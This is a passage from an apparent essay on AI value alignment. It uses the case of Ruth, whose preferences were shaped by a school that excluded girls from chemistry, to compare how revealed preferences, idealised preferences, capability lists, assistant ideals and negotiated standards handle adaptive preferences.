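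Ruth's recent choices show no interest in swimming, but she made them when she had no bus. Kosoy's definition would do better because it includes what she would do if someone offered her a lift. An idealised Ruth who remembered the water vividly might want to go back. A good assistant would mention the lift and accept her answer. Both approaches can handle this case.

A harder case goes back to Ruth's childhood. She wanted to be a chemist, but her school taught chemistry only to boys and told the girls they had no talent for it. By sixteen she found the subject dull. A free evening chemistry course has now opened nearby, and she isn't interested. She knows all about it and has thought it over, but she doesn't change her mind, partly because the same school formed her idea of what is worth her time. Under a perfect definition of preference, she would correctly count as not wanting to go. Critics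 would object that her preference ranking contains no trace of what the school did. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who, for this reason, don't take preferences about work, care and obedience at face value where people live under unequal power.

Idealisation may not help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when oppressive surroundings change what someone wants, the new preferences are no better informed or more rational than the old ones. More information therefore needn't reverse the change. A system also can't simply restore every preference that circumstances suppressed. A man who at thirty gave up hope of playing professional football, and now loves coaching children, has also adapted. His preference ranking could look the same as Ruth's, but it would be cruel to keep reminding him of his old ambition.

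Designers could aim at people's interests instead, meaning what is good for them whether or not they want it. Nussbaum listed things that every person should have a real opportunity to do. Such a list would count Ruth's access to education as important whatever she says about chemistry. Using it would bring back direct specification in a limited form, since the robot would only have to keep the course open to her, not make her attend.

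The role of a good assistant doesn't resolve the case either. A good assistant should let her values grow and also not manipulate them. The robot puts pressure on her if it keeps bringing up the course, but leaves the school's influence undisturbed if it never does, so each option respects only part of the ideal.

Negotiated standards have the same problem at an earlier stage. People who have learned to expect little may agree to rules that give them little, and the agreement would look unanimous. Some philosophers would therefore ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the rules, not just whether anyone did. That test might protect Ruth, but someone would have to decide what she has reason to want, independently of what she does want.
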